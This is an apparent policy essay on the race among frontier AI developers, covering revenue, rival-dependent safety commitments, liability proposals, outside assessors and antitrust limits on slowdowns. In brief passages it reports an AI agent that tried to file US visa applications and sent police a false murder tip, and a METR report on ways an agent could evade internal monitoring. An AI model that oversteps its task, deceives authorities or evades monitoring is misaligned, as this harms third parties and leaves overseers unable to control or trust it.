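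OpenAI trailed Anthropic in revenue after taking the Pentagon's business, but the gap appears to have narrowed within months. In July, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $74.1 billion and OpenAI's was $41.3 billion, a ratio of 1.79, according to an unofficial tracker cited in Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic ARR达741亿美元，大幅领先OpenAI，但增速开始放缓*. By late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion, which reduces the ratio to 1.16. The size of the change is uncertain because the two comparisons use different sources. However, The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and the company has warned investors that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

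The evidence is therefore consistent with caution doing little harm to a successful company, but it does not show what would happen to a weaker one. Anthropic had one of the best models available, and a developer with an inferior product might not survive losing its largest customer.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers have openly linked their precautions to what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time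 that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that the company plays down its willingness to pay for safety. Companies in the race model would behave the same way. But managers who wanted to cut costs anyway could also blame competition, and a policy written for investors may not show how a company would act in an emergency.

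Anthropic's finances give it reasons both to be patient and to hurry. Mowshowitz notes that it had about $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so it was not about to run out of money. But it had committed to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, nearly all of it on computing. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which is above its annualised revenue in October.

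In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was unusually good at hacking, and asked them to use it to find and repair flaws in their software. On 9 June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. Anthropic's revenue kept rising during the restriction, which lasted about two months. The restriction may have cost Anthropic some sales, but it still had a product that its partners wanted, so this case is weak evidence of what a delay costs when nobody can use the model.

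### How long a technical lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 was therefore alone in first place for no more than eight days.

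The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is normally worth

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

At the same rate, a developer that holds a model back for two months loses a little over two points. If skipping precautions saves that much time, it is enough to change which developer leads in a given month. But these scores cover only released models, and a company may be further ahead with a model it uses internally. A combined score can also hide a large lead in one important skill, such as hacking.

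| | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 alone in first place | at most 8 days |
| Restricted release of Mythos | about 2 months |
| Typical time to close a five-point gap | 4.3 months |
| First court order against the Pentagon's actions | 4 weeks |
| California court's final ruling | 6 months |
| Appeals court's ruling | 7 months, rehearing request pending |
| States' case against Meta over minors, from investigation to settlement | about 5 years |

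Courts can act quickly when a company requests an emergency order and shows immediate harm. The Pentagon cases were also unusually fast because the judges agreed to speed them up. A case about harm from an AI model would more likely resemble the one against Meta. At the current rate, the best score would rise by 70 points in five years. By then, the model that caused the harm would be long obsolete, and its developer might already have won or lost the competition.

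### When a lead could become permanent

A short lead is usually worth little by itself. Under the window condition with δ = 0.98 a month, a developer that triples its profit for four months by cutting corners gains overall only if it afterwards keeps at least 83 percent of what it would have earned by being careful. It would keep that much if it had used the four months to pull permanently ahead, but not if it had lost its customers' trust.

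AI that speeds up AI research is the most plausible way for this to happen. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If the two leading developers followed the same path 4.3 months apart, AI progress that was five times as fast would widen the gap between them from five points to 25. The leader could use its better models to find the next improvement sooner, win most of the customers and buy more computing power. It might also be able to attack rivals' systems or persuade a government to restrict them.

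But even a larger gap may close. The follower in this example still reaches the leader's current level 4.3 months later, and its own research then speeds up too. To stay ahead permanently, the leader must use those months to prevent the follower from catching up. Ideas also spread as researchers change jobs and learn from published work. Computing power, which no developer controls alone, may also continue to limit progress. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, and Axios notes that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

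Customers don't seem to be tightly locked in either. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the Treasury removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into more of its work, wanted up to six months to replace it. This lock-in is much weaker than Binance's.

A permanent lead is therefore possible, but it requires more than faster progress. Developers may still behave as if a few months will be decisive. Believing that the winner takes everything would make them skip precautions, even if the belief were false.

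### A reputation that rivals share

A careless developer can damage trust in its rivals as well as itself. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) examines what happens when outsiders can't fully tell a group's members apart and judge each one partly by the group's past behavior. If outsiders distrust the group, a member gains little by behaving well, so bad conduct continues and justifies the distrust. New members inherit the bad reputation, which can persist after all the members who caused it have left.

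Suppose an incident at one of five equal developers costs the industry $10 billion in lost trust, spread evenly. The company responsible loses $2 billion. If it saved $3 billion by skipping the precaution that would have prevented the incident, it still gains $1 billion overall, while its rivals together lose $8 billion.

In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company told the authorities only months after the events. The White House responded by ordering all frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*).

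There is less evidence that customers treat developers as a group. Grok's sexualised images did not stop Gemini from growing, and Anthropic's business customers worried specifically about its dispute with the Pentagon. A catastrophe might change that if people blamed AI in general. Shared reputation gives developers a reason to push one another to be careful, but it also means that most of the damage from one developer's carelessness falls on the others.

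### Making developers pay for harm

Liability would make a developer pay for harm to outsiders. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability the developer pays even if it was careful. Kahn compares this to owning a tiger, since in many places the owner is responsible for anyone it hurts.

The idea has support from people who disagree about regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Members of Congress want to change the law:

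- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new regulation put the senator at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).
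- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- Other senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

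Eastland reports that few precedents exist for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent causes harm, since both influence what it does. Strict liability could discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, because they can't control what others do with them. Kahn also warns that strict liability might push developers into their customers' markets, perhaps because a developer that sells the finished service can control how people use its model.

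Liability also makes companies pay late, and only up to the point of bankruptcy. To a company that discounts the future at 2 percent a month, a dollar of damages due in five years costs 30 cents today. Harm of $1 trillion from a disaster would be nearly eight times Anthropic's cash. Insurance could help by making developers pay for risk in advance, but insurers have been withdrawing from AI (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the rare disaster that matters most in the race model.

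### Outside assessors and agreements to slow down

Outside assessors can reveal carelessness before it causes harm. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

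Such access can produce results. A METR report in October described several ways an AI agent inside OpenAI could avoid the company's monitoring, which OpenAI has since extended. But the assessors work under terms the companies agreed to, and they cannot stop a release. In a short race, exposure alone would not deter a developer that expected to win the prize anyway. Assessors could be more useful for reassuring rivals. Conditional strategies require each developer to know what the others are doing, and when p is between 0.67 and 0.78, that knowledge could be enough to keep everyone careful.

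An agreement to slow down would address the race directly, because no developer would fall behind by taking more time. Anthropic calls its version "pacing the frontier" and, as Mowshowitz notes, will not attempt it alone. Every important developer would have to take part, and Han and colleagues' results for five teams suggest that this becomes harder with more competitors. In October, while the idea was under discussion, Meta said that its new model had reached the frontier.

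Competition law may also hinder a coordinated slowdown. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The allegation is not absurd, because rivals that agree to release fewer or later products can harm customers, much as price-fixing did in the vending machine simulation. But a public statement supporting a slowdown is not necessarily an agreement, and the court had not decided the question.

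Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish agreements to run specific tests from agreements to limit supply, but the distinction would be hard to maintain because a three-month test also delays the product by three months. A law that required every developer to run the same test would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that refused to sign an agreement, although developers in other countries could still ignore it.
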